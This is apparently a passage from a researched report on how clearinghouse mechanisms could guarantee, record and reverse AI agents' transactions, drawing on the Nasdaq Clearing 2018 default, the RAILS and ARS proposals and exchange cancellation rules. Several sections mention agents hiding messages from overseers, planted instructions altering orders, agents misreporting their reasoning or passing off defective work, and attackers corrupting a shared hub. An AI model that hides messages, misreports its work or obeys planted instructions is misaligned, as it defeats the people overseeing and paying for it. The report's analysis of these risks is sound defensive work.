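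The order in which losses are absorbed also gives members and the CCP reasons to be careful. A member that takes risks loses its own money first, and a CCP that sets margin too low loses its own capital before the other members pay anything.

Initial margin should cover at least 99% of the estimated outcomes for each member, according to The OTC Space's *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivative Primer 4*, and the default fund is for the rare cases beyond that. The usual test of the fund's size, Cover 2, requires margin and the fund together to cover the losses if the two members whose failure would cost the most both fail in extreme but plausible markets. A New Zealand standard, reproduced by RegAlert, applies this test to CCPs that do complex business or matter to several countries, and requires other CCPs to cover the failure of only one member. Both tests count a member and its affiliates as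 one.

### One trader's default in 2018

A default by Einar Aas, a Norwegian power trader, triggered such a waterfall at Nasdaq Clearing, the CCP for a Nordic electricity market. Aas cleared his own trades and had bet on the gap between Nordic and German power prices. On 10 September 2018 the gap widened 17 times more than its average in earlier sessions, according to *Deconstructing default*, an article from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Aas missed a margin call that day, and Nasdaq Clearing began default procedures early the next morning. It invited four of the market's 166 members to bid for his positions, according to its *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018).

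The auction left a loss of €114 million beyond what Aas had posted. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million of it, and the remaining €107 million came from the other members' contributions, about 64% of a €166 million fund. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reported that the fund had held only €74 million in March, before two increases. At that size, the fund and Nasdaq Clearing's €7 million would have left €33 million uncovered.

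The surviving members had two business days to make up the loss or face default themselves, according to *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* (Buli, 2021). Reuters reported that the Finnish energy company Fortum put its share at about €20 million. Nasdaq Clearing also added 200 million Swedish kronor (about €19 million) of its own capital for 90 days, and later extended this until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018).

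Nasdaq called the price move a "Black Swan". Its risk model allowed for a move of up to €4, and the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.6, according to Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power*. But other members besides Aas also had too little margin. *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports 49 margin breaches among clearing members in disclosures to the end of that September.

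Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor in 2021 for serious deficiencies, and a Stockholm court upheld the fine (PostTrade 360). The regulator clarified that it had not established that an error in the margin calculation caused the losses (Finansinspektionen, 2021).

The guarantee protected the traders on the other side of Aas's bet, but most of the money came from firms that had no part in the bet. After the default, Nasdaq Clearing said it would require more margin, to move risk from the shared fund back to each portfolio's owner.

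### When guarantees fail or cost too much

CCPs survived Lehman's failure in 2008, but some earlier clearinghouses failed. In Paris in 1974, sugar prices collapsed after a steep rise, and the clearinghouse could not collect from traders who had bet on further gains. In Kuala Lumpur in 1983, brokers defaulted on palm oil contracts after a market squeeze. In Hong Kong in 1987, the October crash left the futures exchange's guarantee corporation with far too little capital, and the government and banks had to arrange a rescue. One company there monitored members' positions and another carried the guarantee, so the company doing the monitoring stood to lose little if a member defaulted.

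Even a sound guarantee benefits some traders more than others. Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky argue in *Loss Sharing in Central Clearinghouses* that the usual loss-sharing rules favour dealers with balanced positions over traders with one-sided ones. CCPs tend to share losses according to each member's net risk. A dealer who has bought and sold similar amounts has little net risk and so pays little, even though it relies on the CCP for many trades. A trader with one-sided positions pays more and gains less from netting.

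Most companies that use agents would also either only buy or only sell, and could pay for a guarantee that mainly helps the few that do both.

### Deciding whether an agent performed

A guarantee against missed payments would not help when an agent pays on time for the wrong thing. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes an agent that buys a 65-watt laptop charger for a user who needed a 100-watt one. The charger costs $45, within the agent's $60 limit, and comes from an approved shop. The shop ships exactly what the agent ordered, so neither the shop nor the card network has any reason to object.

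RAILS is a proposed clearinghouse protocol for AI agents. As in the other proposals for agents, "clearing" means judging performance, and the protocol leaves the pooling of losses to others. Two employees of Evolutionairy AI wrote the proposal, and the company is developing RAILS as a product.

Before the purchase, the parties sign a description of the task, the tests for success and the weakest grade of evidence that may decide the payment. For the charger, the signed terms require 100 watts. Afterwards, the protocol collects evidence and grades each item. From weakest to strongest, the grades are:

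- the agent's own report
- a statement the agent has signed
- a signed statement from an outside witness, or a receipt from a system with no stake in the result (neither of these two outranks the other)
- a record certified by protected hardware or a similarly secure system
- a mathematical proof that a computation was correct.

Several verifiers then examine the evidence. They can be simple programs, language models or people, and each must declare which items it relied on. A verdict doesn't count if the weakest of those items falls below the agreed minimum. In the charger example, a language model accepts the agent's claim that the charger matches the request. The protocol ignores that verdict because the minimum for payment is an outside receipt, and the agent's claim falls below it. Another verifier compares the manufacturer's or catalogue's specification with the signed terms and finds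 the wrong wattage. The protocol then instructs the card network to hold or reverse the payment.

In a second example, the result is partial. A coding agent fixes a fault in a payments service for $1,500 but adds an outside software package that the contract forbade. RAILS releases $1,300, withholds $200 for removing the package, and holds the agent's $500 collateral through a 24-hour appeal period.

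RAILS gives a verifier that consults both a witness statement and an outside receipt the grade below both, because neither outranks the other. If the minimum grade required is a witness statement, a verifier that used one would lose its vote by also consulting the receipt. RAILS combines the remaining verdicts by weighted majority by default, yet in the coding example one failed check out of five is enough to find that the agent broke the rules. A working system would have to state which checks can settle a question alone.

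### What RAILS guarantees

The protocol's main formal claim, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call soundness, is that no significant payment goes through on evidence below the minimum the parties set. They acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions. The claim depends on the evidence being graded correctly and on verifiers being honest about what they relied on.

Soundness doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right. A verifier can misread good evidence, and the parties can set the minimum too low or leave the wattage out of the signed terms. In Chiu's laboratory example, RAILS could catch the impure compound only if the order specified the purity. Soundness also doesn't cover the size of the margin.

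de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the protocol on 180 synthetic cases with nine language models as judges. When the models judged alone and had only an agent's own report, they approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four that approved none of it also approved no more than half of the legitimate work. With RAILS, none of the nine let defective work through on that evidence. But this result follows from the rule, because RAILS refuses to settle on an agent's own report whether the work is good or bad.

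A strict minimum standard of evidence can stop payments from settling. In a separate simulation, with payments from $1 to $100,000, requiring certified records for everything blocked all settlements. Letting small payments clear on weaker evidence raised the share that went through to 40.7%. Dishonest verifiers are another weak point, because an attacker could collect many payments before they are caught. Detecting colluding verifiers typically took about 547 rounds of audits when the system audited 2% of cases, and about 46 rounds when it audited 40%.

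RAILS would set margin and decide when someone forfeits it, while other institutions held the money and absorbed the losses. Hong Kong had a similar division in 1987. The operator of RAILS should probably also put up some capital, to be used before the members' contributions, so that lax decisions would cost it money.

### Escrow and underwriters

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which instead starts from the money and sets rules for payments, collateral and claims. Most of the researchers work at universities or large technology companies, but two are at t54.ai, the startup that publishes the standard's software, and one is at Virtuals, which has its own protocol for agent commerce. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) identifies one of the two at t54.ai as its founder.

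For a job such as writing a report, ARS has a third party hold the fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. Escrow is not enough when the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. For those jobs, the user can pay an underwriter a premium for cover, and the underwriter may require the agent's provider to post collateral.

In the paper's example, an agent converts $10 into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges a 20-cent premium and requires $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the whole $10 and the loss is fully covered, $1 comes from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. So the premium covers the expected loss only if such failures happen less than about 2.2% of the time (0.20/9). If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can still go ahead without cover.

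Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure probability of 15%. If *M* is the user's money, *D* the collateral and *p* the estimated probability of failure, the premium is

(1 + *λ*) × *p* × (*M* − *D*),

where *λ* is an extra charge for costs, capital and profit. The results below assume that the underwriter estimates *p* correctly.

| Extra charge (*λ*) | Jobs for which users chose cover | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
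|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| 1 | 12.6% | 24% | positive |

The underwriter's balance was highest, at 9,431, with an extra charge of 60%. Hua and colleagues take the negative balance with no extra charge as evidence that underwriters need one. Underwriters do need one to survive bad luck. But with accurate estimates and no extra charge, the formula makes the underwriter break even on average, so the exact loss reflects one random run. The reductions in users' losses also leave out the premiums users paid, which makes the cover look more valuable than it was.

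Bad estimates do far more damage. When the underwriter missed every risky job, cover looked cheap, so users chose it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended with a balance of −67,483. High demand for cover is therefore poor evidence that an underwriter is sound. Hua and colleagues conclude that modelling the risk is the bottleneck, because the rules for moving the money are comparatively easy.

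ARS also needs someone to decide whether a job succeeded, and RAILS is meant to meet that need. The simulation draws each job's failure independently, so it can't show what happens when many agents fail for the same reason.

### When members share a model

Suppose a hub has 20 members, each of which could lose $5 million beyond its margin. A fund of $10 million covers two failures and so meets Cover 2. If each member has a 2% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of three or more failures is about 0.7%.

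Now suppose that eight of the members run their agents on the same AI model, and that their 2% risk comes entirely from a fault in that model. The fault might make their agents order so many wrong goods that the companies can't pay compensation. Each member is as likely to fail as before, and the average yearly loss is still 2. But the chance of exhausting the fund triples to about 2.2%, and if the shared fault occurs, it alone costs 40. The fund pays 10, and the 12 survivors split the remaining 30. Each pays 2.5, which is five times its original contribution of 0.5 and doesn't include the cost of refilling the fund.

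Nagaraj and Lee's result implies that adding members that use the same model would not help. A large call could also push surviving members into default. *What do central counterparties default funds really cover?* warns of such second-round failures among conventional CCPs.

Cover 2 already counts affiliated firms as one member, and a hub could do the same for members that depend on the same model. The two largest units would then be the group of eight and any single member, so the fund would need 45 instead of 10. If the hub charged the extra 35 to the group, each of the eight would pay about 4.4 more, nearly the full 5 that it could lose, so companies with the same weakness would gain almost nothing by insuring one another.

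### Could margin price a common fault?

Margin would also have to deal with moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose $300 of extra testing would cut a provider's chance of causing a $50,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The testing saves $500 on average, so a provider that bears the whole loss should pay for it. If the provider's share stops at $10,000 of collateral and the fund pays the rest, testing saves the provider only $100. More collateral would restore the incentive but drive some providers away. Hua and colleagues assume in their simulation that 90% of providers accept a negligible collateral demand and only 10% accept one equal to the user's money.

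Choosing a model creates a similar problem. A company that picks the most popular model may get the best agent for its own purposes but make the whole fund less safe. Margin based on the company's own record would not reflect this risk, because in the example each member's failure rate stays at 2%. The hub would need to add a charge that rises with the number of members using the same model.

Setting that charge would be difficult. Nasdaq Clearing held too little margin even with about seven years of daily prices, and a new version of an AI model has no record. Members may not know which model a supplier uses, and the fault could lie in a shared tool rather than the model. Grouping models by developer would be too crude, because in the RAILS tests one of Google's models approved 43.3% of the defective work and another approved 96.7%.

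A hub could give members' agents the same difficult tasks and record which agents fail on the same ones. This would roughly measure shared weaknesses, though it would miss faults that the tasks didn't trigger. Until hubs have such data, they could limit each guarantee to a fixed sum backed mainly by the provider's own collateral, and keep the shared fund for missed payments.

It would be safer for the hub to collect the extra charge from the start than to raise margin only after discovering a fault. When markets fell in March 2020, CCPs' initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion over the month, and firms had to find the cash when many others needed it too. A late increase at the hub would put the same pressure on all eight members at once, possibly while their agents were out of service.

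## What a hub can see and contain

To set margin and limits sensibly, a hub has to know what each member has promised to everyone else, which the member's trading partners usually don't know. In 2008, a bank that had bought protection from AIG could read its own contract, but the contract's value depended on how many other contracts AIG had sold. Agents could create similar problems. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

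### Selling more protection than one can pay for

*Counterparty risk externality* (Acharya and Bisin, 2014) models an insurer that sells protection against a bad state of the economy with a 10% chance of occurring. In the paper's numerical example, if the units are read as millions of dollars, the insurer will have $10 million to pay claims in the bad state. If it has promised more, the buyers share the $10 million in proportion to their contracts. An insurer that defaults also suffers a further penalty, such as losing customers, in proportion to the total it promised.

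Buyers cannot see how much the insurer has sold to others. They pay less for each contract because they expect the insurer to default, but the price does not depend on its total sales, so each extra contract seems to bring it more money. If default costs the insurer 50 cents per dollar promised, it promises about $11 million and pays 91 cents on the dollar. If default costs 1 cent, it promises about $548 million and pays about 2 cents. Buyers respond by buying more contracts, which dilutes each one further.

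Insurers as a group gain nothing from overselling. In both cases, buyers pay about $3.25 million in total, because they are really paying for $10 million of cover, and default costs the insurers about $5.5 million if the bad state occurs. The overselling stops only when default costs more than about 55 cents per dollar promised.

A central record of everyone's positions lets the price of a contract depend on the total the insurer has promised. An insurer that promises $20 million gets half as much per contract as one that promises $10 million. Promising the second $10 million would therefore add the cost of default without raising the total premium, so the insurer stops at $10 million. Acharya and Bisin prove more generally that the resulting market is efficient, given the contracts available and each party's freedom to default, even if the hub does not guarantee or net anything.

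The proof requires that traders see the positions when they trade. A registry open only to regulators does not change the price an insurer faces, and a report at the end of the day may come too late. Where firms both buy and sell protection, prices must also reflect the positions of each firm's counterparties, because a hedge is worth little if its seller fails. CCPs do not publish their members' positions in anything like this detail.

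Collateral can only partly substitute for seeing all of an insurer's contracts. When an insurer would lose little by defaulting, it might have to post more collateral than it owns, or sell less protection than buyers need. A hidden market alongside the cleared one can also do harm, even if bankruptcy law gives cleared contracts priority. An insurer that has already sold as much protection as it can pay out on may sell more in the hidden market and then default on everyone.

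Agents could oversell in the same way. A company with 100 hours of spare computing time could have its agents promise all of it to each of five buyers. If a hub recorded the promises, the later buyers' agents could refuse or offer less. This works for capacity that someone can count and verify, but it wouldn't help with a supplier that misreads an order.

### Getting both sides to report

Acharya and Bisin assume the hub has a complete record of trades. In *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades*, Leitner (2012) asks how a hub could obtain one when it cannot observe trades and reporting them costs a small fee.

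In the model, each company invests in a project that either produces cash or needs more cash halfway through. There are two types of company, and one has spare cash exactly when the other needs it. Each company therefore needs just one contract, under which the side with spare cash pays the other. A company that fails to pay loses its project.

Suppose each company starts with $100, the payment is $80 and a finished project is worth $270. A company can cheat by spending its $100 and signing contracts with many partners. Half the time they all owe it money, and the other half it defaults on all of them. With *n* contracts it expects

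100 + ½ × 80*n* = 100 + 40*n* dollars.

Four contracts bring $260, less than the $270 from honest behaviour, but five bring $300. The hub should therefore set a limit of four reported contracts and tell companies when a potential partner has reached it.

This limit of four contracts also gives companies a reason to report. If two companies hide a contract between them to save the fee, each can still sign four more, and with five contracts cheating pays. Each therefore wants the hub to count the other's contract. Under a limit of two, a hidden contract would bring the total only to three, worth $220 to a cheat, which is too little to make cheating pay. Companies would then have no reason to fear a hidden contract and would stop reporting. At a limit of five, cheating would pay even if everyone reported.

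The hub must not reveal how many contracts a company has while the number is below the limit. An honest company needs only one, so if potential partners could see the number, they would refuse to deal with a company that already had one. No company could then reach five, and the threat that makes companies report would disappear.

Leitner shows that the scheme works even if pairs of companies collude. But the hub has to stick to its rule when it sees a company signing contracts it has no honest use for, and it has to verify what each company owns. The hub also learns only what both sides of a contract know, so if a company secretly spends the money it was supposed to invest, no partner can report it.

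The two models conflict on how much to publish. In Acharya and Bisin's model, buyers need an insurer's total to set a price, whereas in Leitner's the total would mainly arouse suspicion. As a compromise, a hub for agents could answer narrow questions, such as whether a seller still has 20 uncommitted hours of computing time. The buyer would get the fact it needs without seeing the seller's other customers.

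### What clearinghouses miss

A CCP knows the positions it clears, but it does not automatically know what a member holds at other CCPs, has traded bilaterally or has borrowed. A member's positions could look manageable at each of three CCPs but be too large in total. Leitner notes that a firm's incentive to default may depend on several markets, and that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange has arrangements with other clearinghouses to base margin on the combined position.

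Complete records do not prevent misjudgment either. Aas cleared his power trades at Nasdaq Clearing, which still asked him for too little margin.

A hub for agents would also struggle to see what the agents are built on. According to Reed and colleagues, the companies that develop, adapt and use an AI system each know only some of its risks, partly because they keep what they know confidential. A hub that wanted to charge members for a shared weakness would therefore have to make them declare the model behind each order, if they know it.

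A hub can record only the dealings that pass through it, and an agent may end up using another channel, as in Zenity Labs' Telegram demonstration.

### Three depths of recording

A hub could record only the parties to each transaction it handles, the parties and the terms, or the full exchange between the agents. The table's entries are judgments about typical cases.

| Record | Can reveal | Misses | Main costs |
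|---|---|---|---|
| Who dealt with whom, and when | Sudden surges, rings of accounts, dependence on one supplier | Amounts and promises | Exposes business relationships; little computing |
| The terms as well | Overselling, broken limits, duplicate orders, mismatched catalogue numbers | How the agents reached the terms | Exposes prices and plans; needs standard fields |
| The full exchange | Planted instructions, false claims, open collusion | Coded messages and agents' actual reasons | Exposes personal data and negotiating tactics; someone or something must read it |

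Even the shallowest record can be sensitive. If a drug company's agents suddenly contact every supplier of one compound, a competitor with access to the record could guess what the company is developing.

The hub could catch the mismatch in Chiu's laboratory order from the terms alone. The full exchange would matter if the supplier's agent had persuaded the buyer's agent to accept a worse product, or if a planted instruction had changed the order before it reached the hub.

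Reading full exchanges is expensive compared with the payments agents currently make. Suppose a purchase involves 20,000 tokens of text (a token is a short piece of a word) and a language model reads a million tokens for $1. Checking the exchange then costs 2 cents, while the median x402 payment in Harvey's count was between 1 and 10 cents. A hub could read only the large transactions and a random sample of the small ones.

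A hub that can read agents' messages may still misunderstand them. Reid and colleagues list three problems: agents may hide messages inside ordinary text, their communication may drift until people can no longer follow it, and oversight may become overloaded before anyone can intervene. Asking an agent to explain itself may not help because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model's account of its reasoning isn't necessarily connected to how it reached its decision.

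Detailed records also give the hub power over its members. *Informed intermediaries* (Onuchic, 2022) describes traders who can see others' histories. These traders can make trades safer by punishing past defaulters, but they can also use what they know to take a larger share of the gains. Governments might also demand the records.

The best default is probably for the hub to see the terms of each transaction but not the full exchange. Companies could keep the exchanges and send the hub a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from the text. In a dispute, the hub could ask for the exchange and use the code to check that nobody had altered it. This would protect privacy and reduce computing, but the hub would not notice a planted instruction until someone complained.

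### Teams of agents with and without a coordinator

Experiments can partly answer whether a central body contains errors as well as recording them. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools and the same overall computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. In a second, the agents discussed the task, and in a third, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results. A fourth kind had both discussion and a coordinator.

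The table shows how success rates on four of the task sets changed relative to a single agent.

| Task | Separate agents | Discussion among agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-based game | −70% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Coordinators beat separate agents on all four tasks, but discussion among the agents beat a coordinator on three. In the planning game, the failure rate rose from 43.2% with a single agent to 71.8% with a coordinator. Each step depended on the one before, and coordinators split jobs that a single agent could finish in three moves. In financial analysis, where the parts were easier to separate, the failure rate fell from 65.1% with a single agent to 36.9% with a coordinator.

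In the best-known result, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents only 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The separate agents were also a weak comparison, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out any step that compared their answers. Central coordination also added an overhead of 285% relative to a single agent, against 263% for discussion and 58% for separate agents.

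*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple theory of why a centre might help. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a job and each makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others. A hub catches a share *d* of the errors, and the job fails if any error survives. The probability of failure is then

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

If ten agents each have a 5% error rate, the job fails 40% of the time without a hub. A hub that catches 80% of errors reduces this to about 10%, but one that catches 20% reduces it only to 34%. Routing everything through one place therefore helps only if the hub catches errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, although they measure something other than the failure probabilities in the formula. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when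 the agents share a model. If the hub uses that model too, it may miss the errors they make.

### One faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models.

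Performance fell by 5.5% on average in hierarchies, where one agent sat above others that could talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passed its work to the next. It also fell more in programming (22.6%) than in translation (4.7%).

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a top agent that sees several agents' answers to the same problem. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the resilience comes from having a central agent and how much from comparing several answers. A hub that receives one order from one buyer has no second version to compare it with.

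In both sets of experiments, the agents were also supposed to work toward the same goal. A coordinator knows that goal, assigns the work and may be able to overrule its team. A hub among strangers has only the information each side gives it, and a buyer and seller may both want to hide something. The hub can send an agent back to try again only if its rules allow it. The experiments therefore support giving hubs specific checks, such as comparing an order with its confirmation, but they provide little evidence about whether a hub can police a market.

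### When the centre is faulty

The faulty agent in Huang and colleagues' main tests was always a worker, such as a programmer or debater, and never the judge or critic that gave the final answer. Their results therefore do not show how a hierarchy performs when its top agent is unreliable.

Suppose a hub handles 1,000 transactions a day, 50 of which contain errors, and it catches 40 of those, leaving 10. If a bad update makes it corrupt all 1,000 on one day in a hundred, the average rises to about 20 errors a day, which is still fewer than the original 50. But on the bad day every member is affected at once, and a fund that could easily cover ten errors may not cover a thousand.

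A false record can be worse than no record. In Acharya and Bisin's example, buyers who cannot see how much the insurer has promised in total expect some default and pay less. If a hub mistakenly reports that total as $10 million when it is $20 million, buyers pay full price for contracts that will return only half the promised amount.

Someone might also corrupt the hub on purpose. Nagaraj and Lee show that a model shared by many agents attracts attackers when the potential gain grows with the number of agents but the resources needed for the attack do not. The same reasoning applies to a shared hub. Nagaraj and Lee also find a limit to detection, similar to their result on shared models, so a second monitor that misses the same things as the first would add little.

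Members can provide some protection themselves. Each could keep signed copies of its orders and regularly compare them with the hub's record, and the hub could let members contest an entry before acting on it. Huang and colleagues tested something similar inside teams of agents, letting every agent challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to review and correct them. In the two more vulnerable systems they tried this on, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent.

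## Cancelling and reversing agents' mistakes

Some mistakes will get past every check, and then someone has to decide whether the transaction stands. Stock exchanges have detailed rules for this.

### How an exchange cancels a trade

US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous", meaning it has an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the name of the security. An older version of NYSE's *Rule 7.10. Clearly Erroneous Executions* gives a member firm that sent an order by mistake 30 minutes from the trade to ask for a review. An officer of the exchange usually rules within 30 minutes of the request, and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day. The officer can also act without a request.

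The officer compares the disputed price with a reference price, normally the last sale price before the trade. To qualify during regular hours, the disputed price must differ from the reference by at least 10% for shares worth up to $25, 5% for shares worth up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. If a share last sold at $40, a mistaken purchase must be at $42 or more to qualify. When one event affects 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold is 30%.

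Either side has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of one exchange official and representatives of two member firms with no connection to the trade. A firm that loses its appeal pays $500. In the largest events, the officer can rule out appeals because traders need to know at once which trades stand.

Exchanges now rely mainly on price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. For trades made off the exchanges, the rule is *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Since October 2022, a trade inside the bands during regular hours has normally stood under this rule. FINRA can still review a trade if the bands were missing, if a technical fault let the trade through outside them, or if they were based on a wrong reference price. NYSE Chicago made the same change. In its filing, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory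 Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), it wrote that the bands arguably protect investors better than cancellation because they prevent the bad trade.

### The 60% line of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, before price bands existed, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, found that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the exchanges and FINRA agreed after the market closed to cancel trades priced more than 60% away from the securities' 2:40 p.m. prices.

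For a share worth $40 at 2:40, the cutoff for cancelling a sale was $16. An investor who sold at $15.90 got the shares back, but a sale at $16.10 stood, and the seller lost almost $24 a share.

The line could also cancel one of two offsetting trades and leave the other in place. Suppose a trading firm bought the share at $15 and sold it seconds later at $30, expecting to earn $15. The exchanges cancelled the purchase because it was 62.5% away from the reference price, but the sale was only 25% away and stood. The firm now owed a share it didn't have, and buying one at the recovered price of $40 left it with a $10 loss.

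FOW quotes the regulators' finding that during the crash some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or stopped trading, partly because cancellations might leave them with one side of a trade. A joint CFTC-SEC advisory committee concluded that unclear rules on which trades would be cancelled had added to the uncertainty that makes traders withdraw. Cancellation was meant to protect investors from absurd prices, but the prospect of it discouraged buyers who could have kept prices from falling so far.

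After the crash, the SEC approved rules that gave exchanges less discretion. Trades on either side of a fixed threshold still have very different outcomes, but a buyer who knows the threshold can at least bid just inside it.

### New York, January 2023

The New York Stock Exchange normally opens trading in each security it lists with an auction that sets the day's first price. On 24 January 2023, it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 securities because staff had left a backup system running overnight. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), one company's shares swung by more than 27% within milliseconds of the opening at 9:30. Some of the first trades were so far from the market price that the price bands based on them were wrong, and 84 securities went into trading pauses.

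Staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09. By then, the older rule's 30-minute deadline for members to request a review would have passed for the first trades, but the exchange could still act on its own initiative. It cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities, according to a statement published by Markets Media. To be cancelled, a trade had to have occurred after 9:30 but before the price bands arrived, at a price beyond the permitted distance from the reference.

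Other firms had to claim compensation. NYSE members can claim net losses from a fault in the exchange's systems, but not losses from their own faulty software or orders (NYSE memo, 2022). For example, a member that lost $50,000 on one stock and gained $20,000 on another in the same incident could claim $30,000. Bloomberg (2023) reported that roughly 40% of the claims did not qualify, including some for trades on other exchanges that the wrong New York prices had triggered. The exchange eventually paid members more than $5.77 million, and in 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty.

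A hub for agents would leave similar gaps if it compensated only for transactions it handled itself. Agents that read its prices and bought elsewhere would get no compensation.

### London, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had wider discretion when the price of nickel more than doubled in a few hours on 8 March 2022, to over $100,000 a tonne. Companies that had bet on a fall faced enormous losses. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It argued that the market had become disorderly. Margin calls at those prices would have come to almost $20 billion, and several clearing members might have defaulted.

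Buyers and sellers had agreed to the prices without any typing errors, and the cancellation took away the sellers' profits. Anyone who had hedged elsewhere could lose more than their profit. Suppose a trader sold 100 tonnes on the LME at $80,000 a tonne and bought the metal from a supplier at $75,000 a tonne, for an expected profit of $500,000. After the cancellation, the trader still owned metal that had cost $7.5 million and was worth $4.8 million at the previous day's closing price of about $48,000 a tonne.

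The hedge fund Elliott sued for about $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street for about $15 million. The High Court in London rejected both claims in November 2023. It held that the LME's rules allowed the exchange to cancel the trades and that the exchange had not used this power irrationally. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The FCA nevertheless fined the LME £9.2 million in 2025 for weak controls, because junior staff on the night shift had switched off the price bands while the price was rising sharply.

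The courts decided only whether the cancellation was lawful, not whether it was wise. Cancelling probably prevented a chain of defaults. But a trader who expects an exchange to undo extreme prices has less reason to sell into a shortage, and a firm with a dangerous position has less reason to reduce it. The LME's owner also owned the clearinghouse that would have had to deal with the defaults. A hub that guarantees agents' transactions would have the same conflict of interest if it could cancel transactions that were about to cost it money.

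### Why some payments are final

Customers can easily challenge card payments, as the traveller with the one-hour connection could with a credit card. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the card networks give customers more protection than the law requires and fund it with merchants' fees. Every buyer therefore helps pay for reversals, to the extent that shops pass those fees on in their prices.

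Customers can also abuse easy reversal by claiming that a purchase was not delivered as agreed when they simply dislike what the agent chose. A merchant that attracts too many disputes may face penalties from its payment processor, according to the Mondaq article.

Large transfers between banks are final within moments, and a sender who makes a mistake has to get the money back from the recipient. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon but accidentally sent them almost $900 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million, which Citibank recovered only after an appeals court ruled in its favour in September 2022. The payment system never reversed the transfers, but courts can still decide who should have the money after a payment is final.

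The law protects finality because recipients use the money immediately. Several European countries once had "zero-hour" rules, under which a bankruptcy took effect from the previous midnight, so a court could undo payments the failed bank had made earlier that day. A recipient that had already passed the money on might then fail as well. A 1998 European directive protects transfers in designated payment systems from such rules.

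Netting makes a reversal even more disruptive. In the earlier example, A owed B $100, B owed C $80 and C owed A $60, so A paid in $40 and B and C each received $20. If the hub later cancels A's $100 debt, A should have received $60 and B should have paid in $80. B may already have spent the $20 it received.

No operator has a general power to reverse blockchain transfers. Users can agree to rewrite the record, as most of the Ethereum network did in 2016 after a thief took about $50 million of its currency from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority refused, and the network split in two. Circle can freeze its stablecoin USDC at an address, which may stop a thief from spending it but does not return it to the buyer. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may send payments over such routes because they are cheaper, and that consumers may not notice the missing protection until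 something goes wrong.

### Which of an agent's actions can be undone

Returning the money is only part of undoing a transaction. An agent's actions fall into three groups according to what happens to everything else.

An action is reversible if undoing it leaves both sides about where they started. For example, if an agent reserves a hotel room and cancels before the deadline, the hotel can sell the room to someone else.

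An action is compensable if a further action or a payment can make up for most of the harm. A buyer can send back a delivered laptop, but someone has to pay for the shipping and the shop may have to sell it as used. A mistaken stablecoin payment is also compensable, since a willing recipient can send the same sum back.

Disclosing data is irreversible. If an agent sends a customer list to the wrong company, that company can promise to delete it, but nobody can check for copies or make its staff forget what they read. Damages may be due, but they would not restore the customers' privacy. Chiu's laboratory order could fall into any of the three groups. The laboratory could cancel it before dispatch or return the compound afterwards, but it could not recover a cell culture that the compound had ruined.

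An action can move from one group to another in an hour, so a hub should record a deadline for each order as well as its group. Sellers could state both in standard fields, along with the cancellation fee.

### Undoing a chain of steps

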